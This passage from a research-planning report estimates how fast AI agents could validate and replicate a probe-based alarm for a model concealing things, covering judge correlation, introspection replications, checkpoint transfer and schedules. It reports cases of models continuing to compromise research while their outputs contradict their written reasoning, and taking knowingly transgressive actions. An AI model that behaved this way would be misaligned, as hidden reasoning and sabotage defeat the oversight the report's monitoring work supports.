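
With 100 agents and r = 0.3, this gives 100/30.7, or about 3.3. The formula can also be written as 1/(r + (1 − r)/n), which is Amdahl's law with r as the serial share. The effective number therefore can't exceed 1/r:

| Correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
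|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Values this high occur among language models that judge short texts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

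Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to only 1.4. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. These judges made one decision per item, whereas replicating agents collect evidence, so the correlation between agents could be quite different.

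The formula assumes that all agents are equally accurate and that every pair has the same correlation. Kohli used a second method that doesn't need equal correlations and got almost the same answer, 2.16 instead of 2.18. But as Hossain and colleagues point out, the effective number measures the precision of an average and doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also doesn't distinguish a mistake that most agents share from one concentrated in a small group.

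#### Measuring and reducing the correlation

To measure r, the team can give the agents claims about testbeds with known answers, score each agent's verdicts 1 if wrong and 0 if right, and average the correlations between every pair of agents. The claims have to be difficult enough to produce errors. If each agent is right 95% of the time, 40 claims yield only about two errors per agent, which is too few to estimate a correlation. Hossain and colleagues used more than 1,100 items for their main estimate. An agent can easily judge that many short texts but can't carry out that many full replications, so the team's estimate of r would be rough.

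The simplest way to reduce r is to make the replicators differ. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes giving nine copies of Claude slightly different starting points, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, to stop them pursuing near-identical ideas. The concealment team could have some agents use a probe and others an SAE, with each group building its own test cases. It should also keep the groups from reading each other's results. A shared forum helped agents search for training methods in the August study, but it would make a replication less independent.

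Adding different models can help more than adding copies. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. A second training seed of the same judge added only 0.1. However, a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was the most accurate on that dataset, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed group. Weaker models make more errors, even when those errors are independent of the other models' errors.

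Using a model to judge whether a replication succeeded can also introduce bias. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), model judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same provider, because they mark shared mistakes as correct. It makes sense to set a numerical standard in advance, such as a maximum miss rate, so that no model has to make this judgement.

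### Open models as stand-ins

An outside team can avoid many of the company's assumptions, but it depends on the company for access to a closed model's activations. Teams without that access usually rebuild the tools for an open model and test that instead.

Replication can be quick when the tools are simple. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which reported directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions and influence its behaviour. Hong reproduced the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B the same month, without Anthropic's code (*Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, 2026). The main findings also held there, for 171 emotions. This makes it more likely that such directions are common in language models, but it isn't a check of the measurements on Claude.

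A finding that depends on a large dictionary is harder to recheck. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes ahead. Features for possible rhyming words were active at the line break, before the model wrote the next line, and steering at that point changed the line's last word. The work used a dictionary with 30 million features, and neither the model nor the dictionary was public. In September 2026, Jacopin's *Planning or Improvisation?* tested the claim on four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, using much smaller dictionaries.

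In all seven combinations of model, dictionary and rhyme, steering towards a new rhyme worked at only one position, which was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, rather than at the line break. Jacopin also ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that needed no dictionary, replacing the model's entire state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could easily explain.

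Jacopin doesn't treat this as a refutation, because larger models may plan where small ones improvise. The original report also gave no steering strength, and the best strength in Jacopin's tests ranged from 1 to 25. In one case, injecting a different feature raised the effect from a factor of 3.5 to 33,860. A failed replication on a stand-in model could therefore have several explanations. The company could rule some out by publishing its settings and how it selected features.

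### Rechecking the injected-thought result

Claims can change as outsiders recheck them, as happened with a prominent finding about introspection. Anthropic first published the finding in late October 2025, and a version titled *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) followed in January. The researchers steered a model towards a concept, such as "bread", and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

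The experiment needs no dictionary, so others could repeat it quickly on open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that Vogel had reproduced the detection result in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B before the end of 2025. According to Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), at least five groups took up the question within months.

In March 2026, five months after the original, Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, reported a much larger replication with 821 concepts:

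| Model | Highest detection rate at any layer | Highest rate of naming the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% |

Neither model gave a false alarm in the 80 trials without an injection. But when Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models could detect that something was unusual but could not reliably identify it.

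They also added controls that ask a model with an injected thought other questions whose answer should be no. At many layers, the model was just as likely to say that a different model had received a thought, so it was probably biased toward answering "yes". At some layers, detection remained higher than the rate of "yes" answers in any control. Lederman and Mahowald had interpreted one of these controls differently in an earlier version of their paper, so the replication needed correcting too.

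*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, a LessWrong post, reports no successes in 400 trials on one of the same models. The two results are less contradictory than they sound, because the post counted a success only if the model noticed the injection, named the concept, answered coherently and did so immediately. It also tested only two concepts and used compressed weights to save money. A team that tries to replicate the concealment claim could run into the same problem if the claim doesn't specify what counts as a detection.

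In August, ten months after the original, Ferrara tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters. Across more than 78,000 measurements, none could report changes to its own activations better than chance. In two of the models, a simple probe on the activations detected the changes with 75% and 96% accuracy, so the activations contained information that the models didn't report. This favours reading a model's activations over asking it what it is concealing.

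Within ten months, outsiders had narrowed the claim considerably. The evidence from open models suggests that some large models have a limited ability to notice an unusual change, and much less ability to identify it. None of these tests used Claude. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader proposed that the effect came from disruption to the model's output and from clues in the context. The post's author replied that the decisive test would have to use Claude, and that only someone at Anthropic could run it.

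## Repeating the work when a new checkpoint arrives

While outsiders rechecked the introspection claim, Anthropic released several successors to the Claude models the claim was about. A result on Claude Opus 4.1 is only indirect evidence about those successors. The concealment team would face the same problem with its alarm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the release of Mythos 5.1. A ten-week validation of Mythos 5.1 that began on its release day would have ended the day Mythos 5.2 came out.

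### Why an old result may not hold

How much has changed depends on how the company made the new model. If it trained the model from new random weights, the old feature's direction d is useless. Nothing in training makes a concept end up in the same direction twice, and if the new activation vectors have a different length, d has the wrong number of entries. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 (1/√4096) in magnitude, so the old d would almost certainly measure something unrelated to concealment.

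Companies also make new versions by training an existing model further. Most directions probably stay close to where they were. But the new version may conceal things in ways the old version never did, and the old experiments couldn't have covered those.

Companies use results from old models as evidence about new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the models it covers. It also lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

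### What can start before the final weights

A model's activations depend on its weights, and nobody can work out the weights without running the training. A thousand agents could write hypotheses about the next model, but they couldn't test any of them on it until its weights exist. They could get the weights sooner only by making training faster, which is a different project and mostly limited by chips.

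The team can still do a good deal while it waits:

| Work on the concealment claim | Earliest start | What the final weights can change |
|---|---|---|
| Definition, hypotheses and pass marks | Before training ends | Little, unless the model conceals things in a new way |
| Code and test conversations | Before training ends | Small fixes, for example for a new architecture |
| Choice of layer, trial probe or dictionary | An intermediate checkpoint | The best layer and the directions themselves |
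| Trial model organisms and steering | An intermediate checkpoint | Which settings work; the team has to retrain the organisms |
| Miss rate, false-alarm rate and threshold | The final weights | Everything |

A standing library of testbeds covers much of the first two rows, and the team can add its pass marks to it.

Suppose the alarm missed 10% of test cases on the old model. The team plans to run 60 new cases on the final weights and decides in advance to reject the alarm if it misses 12 or more. An alarm that still misses 10% would fail this test only 1.5% of the time, and one whose miss rate had risen to 30% would fail 97% of the time. Agents could run all 60 cases at once. Sixty cases are too few to detect a modest rise in the miss rate reliably, though. An alarm that now misses 15% would fail only 18% of the time.

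Intermediate checkpoints let the team rehearse the rest. Say it needs m days to develop the readout and experiments, and F days to confirm the results on the final weights. Without an intermediate checkpoint, it finishes m + F days after the final weights arrive. If it gets one at least m days early, and late training undoes the result with probability u, the expected wait is

F + u(m + F)

With m = 12, F = 3 and u = 0.25, that is about 7 days instead of 15. The rehearsal saves time on average unless the result fails more than 80% of the time. The rehearsal also uses chips that other teams probably want just before a release.

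Two intermediate checkpoints are better than one because the team can calculate the concealment direction on each and see how far it moved between them. A direction that is still moving is a poor basis for an early decision, and even a stable one could move later if the last stage of training uses very different data.

### What late training can undo

A language model learns to predict text in pretraining. Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, often with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for good results. Post-training can change much of the behaviour that a concealment alarm is meant to catch.

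For example, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* describes tests in which Claude Mythos Preview was given the record of a task where it had already taken small steps to compromise research. An earlier checkpoint continued the attempt in 12% of cases, and a later one in 7%. When the model did continue, its outputs were much more likely than those of other Claude models to conflict with its written reasoning. This is close to the kind of concealment the alarm is meant to detect.

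This measures behaviour, so it doesn't show whether any internal direction moved. But the change would affect the validation even if the feature stayed the same. To collect 60 natural cases, the team would need about 500 runs on the earlier checkpoint and 860 on the later one. An alarm would also be weaker evidence of a real case. If the alarm goes off three times as often on runs where the model continues the attempt as on runs where it doesn't, the chance that an alarm is correct is 29% at the earlier checkpoint and 18% at the later one.

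Some properties are easier to test early than others. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less useful for monitoring. One is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which improved with some architecture changes and in base models that predicted text better. The other is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which RL and training on model-generated data can increase. OpenAI calls both imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor.

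The team can therefore get an early indication of the first ability from the base model, before post-training starts, but it has to measure the second ability again after RL ends. On an intermediate checkpoint, reading the written reasoning might catch nearly everything, so the team might reasonably drop the feature. But after more RL, the model might leave the relevant thoughts out of its reasoning, and the team would need the feature again.

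### Moving a dictionary or probe to a new version

Reusing the old dictionary would save the chips and gradient steps of a new training run. *Compressing* a model, which makes it cheaper to run, is a mild test of this because developers try to leave the behaviour alone. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) compares the original model's dictionary with one trained on the compressed model. One set of tests measures whether changing features alters a chosen fact in the model's output (cause) and leaves other facts alone (isolation). Averaged over five tests of the residual stream, the scores were:

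| Score, out of 1 | Old dictionary | New dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Isolation | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Average of the two | 0.68 | 0.66 |

On average, the old dictionary lost no performance, and even a copy with half its weights pruned scored 0.67. But scores on individual tests varied much more than these averages. The new dictionary scored 0.67 to the old one's 0.60 on one test, and 0.63 to the old one's 0.79 on another, so a good average is weak evidence about any particular feature. Post-training is also a harder case than compression, since its purpose is to change what the model does.

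An old dictionary can at least help locate the change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) starts with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and fine-tunes it separately on four tasks. It then measures the direction in which the activations moved at an early, a middle and a late layer. To find which features the training disrupted, it passes that direction through dictionaries made for the original model. Because the dictionaries stay fixed, any change in their output must come from the model.

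That reasoning is sound, but a fixed dictionary can't contain a feature for something the model learned after the dictionary was trained. The new information would show up partly as reconstruction error and partly as unusual activity in old features, whose labels might then be wrong. The concealment team should check the reconstruction error before it trusts any label, preferably on the transcripts where concealment is most likely.

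Further training can make a probe's threshold wrong even when the probe still separates concealment from honesty as well as before. Suppose the probe's scores on honest transcripts follow a normal distribution, and the team has set the threshold to give one false alarm per thousand. If further training raises every score by half a standard deviation, the AUROC doesn't change, but false alarms rise to nearly five per thousand. On the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned for its incident investigation, that would mean about 2.3 million false alarms instead of 480,000. The team can correct this quickly by resetting the threshold on new transcripts that are nearly all honest.

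The other possibility is that the concealment direction rotates. If the random variation is the same in all directions, a rotation by an angle θ multiplies the distance between the average honest and concealing scores by cos θ. Take a probe for which that distance is three standard deviations:

| | Before | After, with cos θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Cases caught at one false alarm per thousand | 46% | 16% |

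The AUROC is still high, but the alarm now catches about a third as many cases. A report that a probe "transfers" with an AUROC of 0.93 is therefore not enough for this use. Resetting the threshold wouldn't help, so the team needs a new probe direction.

If the new model is unrelated to the old one, the team can try to translate the new model's activations into the old model's. It runs both models on the same text and fits a matrix B that makes B·h_new as close as possible to h_old. It can then apply the old probe w to the translated activations by computing w·(B·h_new). This takes little compute and needs no labels, but both models have to divide the text into the same tokens. A matrix fitted to ordinary text may also translate common concepts well but lose a rare one such as concealment.

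It is usually better to keep the procedure and calculate a new direction. For example, Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a direction calculated from a single pair of prompts, according to Nanda in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The direction was the difference in activations between a prompt saying that the model was in a test and one saying that it was talking to a real user. A team could run the same two prompts through a new checkpoint and have a new direction within minutes.

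Concealment is harder, because a prompt can't simply put the model in that state. Old transcripts are of limited use, because when the new model reads one in which the old model concealed something, its activations represent the old model's concealment. The team has to put the new model in the same situations, let it write its own answers and label those.

Natural language autoencoders need the most new training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start the tool's two language models as copies of the model they want to study, so a new model needs two new copies and another round of RL. A team might save time by training the tool on a late intermediate checkpoint and continuing on the final weights, but it would have to check that old errors hadn't persisted in the descriptions.

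### What changed with Claude Mythos 5.2

Some properties can't be studied in advance because older models hardly have them, as was the case with evaluation awareness. Nanda points out that the steering work on Sonnet 4.5 had only recently become possible, because models a year earlier weren't capable enough for researchers to study the behaviour properly.

A more recent example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI's results suggest that this ability will tend to improve with better base models, so a team could have guessed that Mythos 5.2 would be better at it. But the team couldn't have measured the size of the improvement by studying Mythos 5.1, however many agents it used.

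Lindsey thinks the improvement makes internal monitoring more urgent. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found the same trend in its own models, with GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

This gives the concealment team more reason to want the alarm, but it weakens some of the evidence that the alarm works. If the team labelled its old test cases by checking the written reasoning for a plan to conceal something, all its positive cases come from a model that wrote its plans down. Mythos 5.2 might decide to conceal something within the few tokens before its answer. An alarm that averages the feature's strength over a long stretch of reasoning could miss this, even if the feature still works. The team would need new cases without written plans, and it could prepare the tasks in advance but not the model's answers.

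### The checks before release

The system card for Mythos 5.2 gives an example of interpretability checks that a company repeats for each model. In its automated behavioural audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10 on several internal states. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts connected the state to a concrete choice or action. For evaluation awareness, 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

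These figures come from cheema's (2026) account in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which criticises the card for confusing wording and incomplete results. It mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, and one way to answer it would be to steer against the awareness and repeat the audit, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5. If the readout tools improved between releases, part of the rise from 35% to 43% could come from better detection.

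Anthropic has also used such checks for a claim very similar to the concealment claim. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Researchers would have to measure this again in Mythos 5.2 before applying the finding to that model.

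Companies can reuse the written argument as well as the tools. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the new card's alignment risk update as a "delta", a set of changes to an earlier assessment. That saves reviewers a lot of reading, but it works only if someone has checked that the unchanged parts still apply.

Outside checks may get little time. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through Anthropic's API, with the model's reasoning visible, to test how well the model could do AI research. Access of this kind doesn't normally include activations, so an outside team that wanted to replicate the concealment claim would need more access, and probably more time.

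METR (2026) made its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, 47 days before the release, using a snapshot it later called "Model 3 Early". If the concealment team had received that snapshot the same day, it would have had nearly seven weeks to rehearse. But the name suggests that Anthropic kept working on the model afterwards, so the team would have had to repeat at least its 60-case test on the final weights.

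Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the team could have tested the feature once on the final weights for both products. It would still have needed to measure a separate false-alarm rate for each, because Mythos goes to approved organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research, whose conversations are unlikely to resemble those of Fable's general users.

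## Adding up the schedule

This section combines rough durations for each step into one schedule for the whole validation of the concealment claim. The schedule starts when the team receives the final weights and ends when the replication is finished. The durations in this first version are illustrative. They are in working days and assume that every step succeeds at the first attempt.

### A schedule for the concealment claim

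| Step | What it waits for | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a dictionary | Final weights | 10 | 10 |
| Build testbeds | Final weights | 30 | 6 |
| Run experiments | Dictionary and testbeds | 90 | 3 |
| Review the claim | Experiments | 15 | 15 |
| Replicate it | Review | 25 | 8 |
| **Calendar time** | | **160** | **36** |

The team can train the dictionary and build the testbeds at the same time, so only the longer of the two counts:

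T = max(dictionary, testbeds) + experiments + review + replication

Without agents this gives 30 + 90 + 15 + 25 = 160 days, and with agents 10 + 3 + 15 + 8 = 36. The whole schedule is 160/36, or 4.4, times faster, although the experiments alone are 30 times faster. Review takes up 9% of the calendar time without agents and 42% with them.

Training the dictionary takes 10 days in both schedules. A human team could start it 20 days late without delaying the validation, because the testbeds take 30 days. With agents, the testbeds are ready after six days, so each day the dictionary is late delays the validation by a day.

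This is also why Amdahl's law gives too high a limit on the speedup if the team applies it to the human schedule. The 15-day review is the only step on that schedule's critical path that agents don't shorten, so the law would give a limit of 160/15, or 10.7. But even if agents finished the testbeds, experiments and replication instantly, the dictionary and the review would still take 25 days, so the real limit is 160/25, or 6.4.

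Claude Mythos 5.2 came out ten weeks, or 50 working days, after 5.1. A validation that took 160 working days would last through three such gaps. If it took 36, there would be 14 working days left to use the alarm on the model it was validated on before the next model came out.

### Changing one step at a time

| Change to the schedule with agents | Days | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 36 | 4.4 |
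| Halve review | 28.5 | 5.6 |
| Halve dictionary training | 32 | 5.0 |
| Halve replication | 32 | 5.0 |
| Halve experiments | 34.5 | 4.6 |
| Halve testbed construction | 36 | 4.4 |
| Review grows to 60 days | 81 | 2.0 |

Halving the review time saves five times as many days as halving the experiment time. It's also plausible, because the automated reviewer that Bai and colleagues built can do much of the work of rerunning code and comparing it with the report.

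Halving dictionary training saves four days instead of five, because the testbeds then become the longer branch. Skipping the training altogether would also save four days. A team could skip it by studying an open model that already has public dictionaries. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, provides SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen models. But for six of the seven, the SAEs come from the base model and may miss what post-training changed.

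If agents produce so many claims that review takes 60 days, more than half of the speedup disappears. The whole schedule would then take 81 days and end well after the release of the next model.

The speedup of 4.4 depends heavily on the assumption that agents can cut the experiments from 90 days to three, though halving those three days would change it little. Braun came to expect a speedup of only 1.5 to 2 after moving from toy models to real ones. If agents only doubled the speed of the experiments, the experiments would take 45 days and the whole validation 78, for an overall speedup of 2.1.

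### Replacing guesses with measurements

Published figures exist for parts of four of the five steps.

**Dictionary.** Collecting activations took Goodfire six hours, and by the earlier calculation, training a million-feature dictionary on 32 GPUs would take about 11 hours. If the team has to do three training runs in succession, each taking half a day plus half a day of checking, the whole step takes a little over three days.

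**Experiments.** In the August study, a search took up to two days on a small model and about 60 hours on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a blog version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also describes two longer searches. Teams of 12 agents spent a week each on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce all ten alignment failures together. The schedule below uses the search time for the Claude checkpoint, 2.5 days.

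**Review.** The human reviewers in the MechEvalAgent study took an average of 2.2 hours per project. If each of the 120 experiments takes that long, the concealment team's three reviewers, who together have 12 hours per working day, need 22 working days. This estimate may be too high, because a project usually contains more than one experiment.

**Replication.** In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study in which five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers. They worked by hand in 25 sessions and used a coding agent in another 25. The manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long. That probably understates the benefit, because five manual sessions hit the three-hour limit and no agent sessions did. At that ratio, 25 days of work would take about 12. However, the study only covered rerunning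 existing code, and a full replication also includes work such as training new dictionaries.

The six days for testbeds remain a guess.

| Step, with agents | Illustrative | With measured figures |
|---|---|---|
| Train a dictionary | 10 | 3 |
| Build testbeds | 6 | 6 |
| Run experiments | 3 | 2.5 |
| Review the claim | 15 | 22 |
| Replicate it | 8 | 12 |
| **Calendar time** | **36** | **42.5** |

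The longer review also applies to the human team and raises its total to 167 days, so the speedup is 167/42.5, or 3.9. If the experiments take a full week, as they did on the two larger open models, the speedup falls to 3.7.

None of these measurements comes from validating a feature in a frontier model, so 3.9 isn't necessarily a better prediction than 4.4. The exact time for the dictionary no longer matters as long as it stays below six days. Review now takes more than half of the total, so the most valuable things for this team to measure are the number of reviews and the hours each one takes.

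### Planning another validation

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes advice for judging the schedules of large public programmes, and most of it applies to a small research project too. A team can adapt it as follows:

1. List every step, including ones that other people carry out. GAO's *Ten Best Practices* asks for the activities of contractors as well as those of the programme's owner. For an interpretability claim, the list should include permission to use the checkpoint, the queue for chips, and any outside replication.
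2. Draw an arrow from each step to the steps that need its result, and ask what exactly each later step needs. If a probe is enough for the causal experiments, the arrow from the dictionary to the experiments disappears.
3. Measure how long each step takes, from the moment its inputs are ready until someone can use its output. Record working time, waiting for chips and waiting for people separately.
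4. Add up the durations along each path and find the longest. GAO's *Four Characteristics Of A Reliable Schedule* also asks for the "total float", which is the number of days a step can slip without delaying the end.
5. Shorten the largest part of the longest path, or the next largest if nobody can do anything about that one.
6. Recalculate, because a different path may now be the longest.

In the illustrative schedule with agents, the procedure starts with review. Halving review time reduces the total to 28.5 days. The dictionary is now the largest part, and halving it reduces the total to 24.5 days. Replication is next, at eight days, and halving it gives a total of 20.5 days and a speedup of 7.8. A team that instead spent all its effort on faster experiments couldn't get below 33 days.

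#### Finding out where the time goes

Measuring the durations matters because waiting can take much longer than the work. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one agent designed an image-recognition model over about ten weeks. Training runs and queueing for a shared computing cluster took roughly 90% of that time, and the agent's own activity took the other 10%. An infinitely fast agent would have made the project only 1.11 times as fast.

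Training took at least 1,200 of the 1,680 hours in ten weeks, since the project used about 2,400 GPU-hours and each job ran on one or two GPUs. A shorter queue would therefore have helped less than running several experiments at once. Safdar and Saadeldin ran one experiment at a time because this made it easier to tell which change had caused which result. They also spent one or two hours a day watching for problems that the agent couldn't handle.

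Published computing times can also be approximate. Chanin describes the timings in the SAE benchmark study this way, partly because other people were using the same GPUs. A team that shares its chips should time a step under the load it expects during the validation, which may be heavier than usual if a release is close.

#### Using ranges for parallel steps

Using only the average time for each step can underestimate a schedule when a later step has to wait for two branches. Suppose the dictionary takes either 5 or 15 days and the testbeds take either 2 or 10, with all four combinations equally likely. The averages are 10 and 6 days, as in the illustrative schedule. But the experiments need both, so they can start only after 5, 10, 15 or 15 days, an average of 11.25 rather than 10. The gap tends to grow with more branches, because at least one is more likely to be late. A team with a fixed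 deadline should therefore estimate a range for each step and calculate how likely the whole schedule is to finish in time.

### Common mistakes

#### Counting agent-hours as progress

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with agent use, because compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit it. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

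Agent-hours can also differ greatly from calendar time. In Anthropic's experiment on supervising a strong model with a weaker one, agents did 800 hours of research, or 100 eight-hour workdays, in five calendar days. A planner who entered 100 days of progress into a schedule would be badly wrong about when the next step could start.

Time savings on individual tasks can mislead in the same way. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven staff members would have taken without AI. The estimated savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. METR treats these as a soft upper bound and thinks the true productivity gain is substantially lower. Dividing the human schedule by 13 would give 12 days for the whole validation, which is less than the review alone takes.

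As output increases, the average value of each piece can also fall. METR suggests that AI may make people more than 20 times faster at writing low-stakes code that is only 5–20% as valuable as ordinary code. Similarly, if agents run hundreds of minor variations on an experiment because each one is so easy to run, the team could learn little from most of them and still have to decide which ones to review.

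#### Leaving out reruns

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate one part of a model's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. A typical training run took about three hours on one H200 GPU, but training and searching for good settings on a single layer of Gemma 3 4B took about 300 GPU-hours in total. Evaluation added more than 200 GPU-hours across the project.

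With 100 GPUs, a team could in principle do 100 independent runs in three hours. With eight GPUs, the same 300 GPU-hours of work would take about a day and a half, or longer if the results of some runs determine the settings for others. A schedule that allows three hours for this step is realistic only if the team already knows the right settings.

Repeating whole steps adds more time. If reviewers send the concealment claim back because a control is missing, the team must run a third as many experiments as before and then go through another full review. With agents, this adds 1 + 15 = 16 days, and the total rises from 36 to 52. Without agents, it adds 30 + 15 = 45 days, and the total rises to 205. The speedup falls from 4.4 to 3.9, and the validation with agents now takes two days longer than the 50-day gap between models. Catching the missing control while reviewing the plan would avoid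 nearly all of this delay.

#### Assuming that review time stays constant

Without agents, people rarely run experiments faster than others can check them. Tan observes that the bottleneck has moved to reviewing and trusting the agents, which implies that a plan can no longer assume checking will keep up. At 2.2 hours per review and 12 hours of reviewing a day, reviewers could check about 80 claims in the 15 days of the illustrative schedule and about 330 in the 60 days of the pessimistic version. Reviewing all 1,601 methods from the August study at this rate would take 294 working days, or more than a year.

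A team that wants a decision within 15 days should therefore agree on a rule for choosing those 80 claims before the agents start. If the agents instead submit every claim that looks promising, the length of the schedule depends on how many they find.

### Comparing the result with published forecasts

#### The ten-area automation forecast

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts the order in which ten areas of AI research will become ten times faster because of AI. Five are safety areas and five improve AI capabilities. Each area gets a score from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where a higher score means that automation should help more. The overall score is the weighted average. Training efficiency, which is about using less compute to train and run models, makes a useful comparison:

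| Factor | Weight | Interpretability | Training efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by labour, not compute | 2.5 | 7.88 | 5.25 |
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.88 | 9.12 |
| Routine engineering, not insight | 1.5 | 4.56 | 6.23 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 7.62 | 6.12 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 3.88 | 9.12 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 2.00 | 9.00 |
| Available training data | 0.2 | 4.88 | 7.00 |
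| **Overall** | | **5.53** | **7.09** |

Interpretability ranks seventh of the ten areas and third of the five safety areas. Its low feedback score accounts for nearly all of the gap between it and training efficiency, since the other differences almost cancel out. This fits the schedule fairly well. Agents make the experiments much faster where a program can score them, but the team then has to wait for people to judge what those scores mean.

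The score of 7.88 is probably too high for the concealment claim. It may be right for much interpretability research, which often uses small models, but a dictionary for a frontier model needs a lot of compute. Replacing 7.88 with 4.38, the forecast's score for research on post-training, would lower interpretability's overall score to 4.5.

The scores combine one person's judgements with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, and the forecast took about a week. It lists four things the method leaves out: how far the work can run in parallel, human bottlenecks, partial automation, and researchers moving between areas. The first two account for most of the difference between the schedules with and without agents, so the overall score can't be converted into a speedup. In the illustrative schedule, a tenfold speedup would mean finishing in 16 days, which leaves one day for everything except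 the review.

*Prospects for alignment automation* gives a more optimistic view of interpretability and predicts automated progress relevant to safety. But the argument depends on being able to verify that progress automatically, and the paper says simple automation may work only for safety problems with well-specified objectives. Judging whether a testbed represents real concealment has no well-specified objective, so some human review would remain even if the argument is right.

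#### Forethought's interviews

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, held in March 2024. They considered the scenario described earlier, in which 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace every employee, while compute keeps growing at its usual rate. The researchers' estimates convert into these speedups:

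| Researcher | One of their own past projects | AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5–3 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8–11, possibly much more | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–10 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10 |

Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. They expected small experiments to gain more than large ones, because most of the time in a small experiment is spent writing code and researchers already remove most bugs before a large run. They disagreed much more about how much compute better thinking could save. Estimates of the gain from avoiding every bug ranged from 5% to a factor of five. One researcher thought that better allocation of people and chips could speed up a project by a factor of 10 to 100, while another said it "doesn't matter very much".

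The illustrative speedup of 4.4 falls within the range of these estimates, but for a different reason. In Forethought's scenario, AI systems have replaced all the staff, so nothing waits for a human reviewer. If AI reviewers did the same job 30 times as fast, review of the concealment claim would take half a day, and the schedule would shrink to 21.5 days, a speedup of 7.4. Training the dictionary would take nearly half of the remaining time, which is the kind of bottleneck the researchers predicted. Whether compute or review limits a validation therefore depends heavily on whether the company will accept an AI system's approval.

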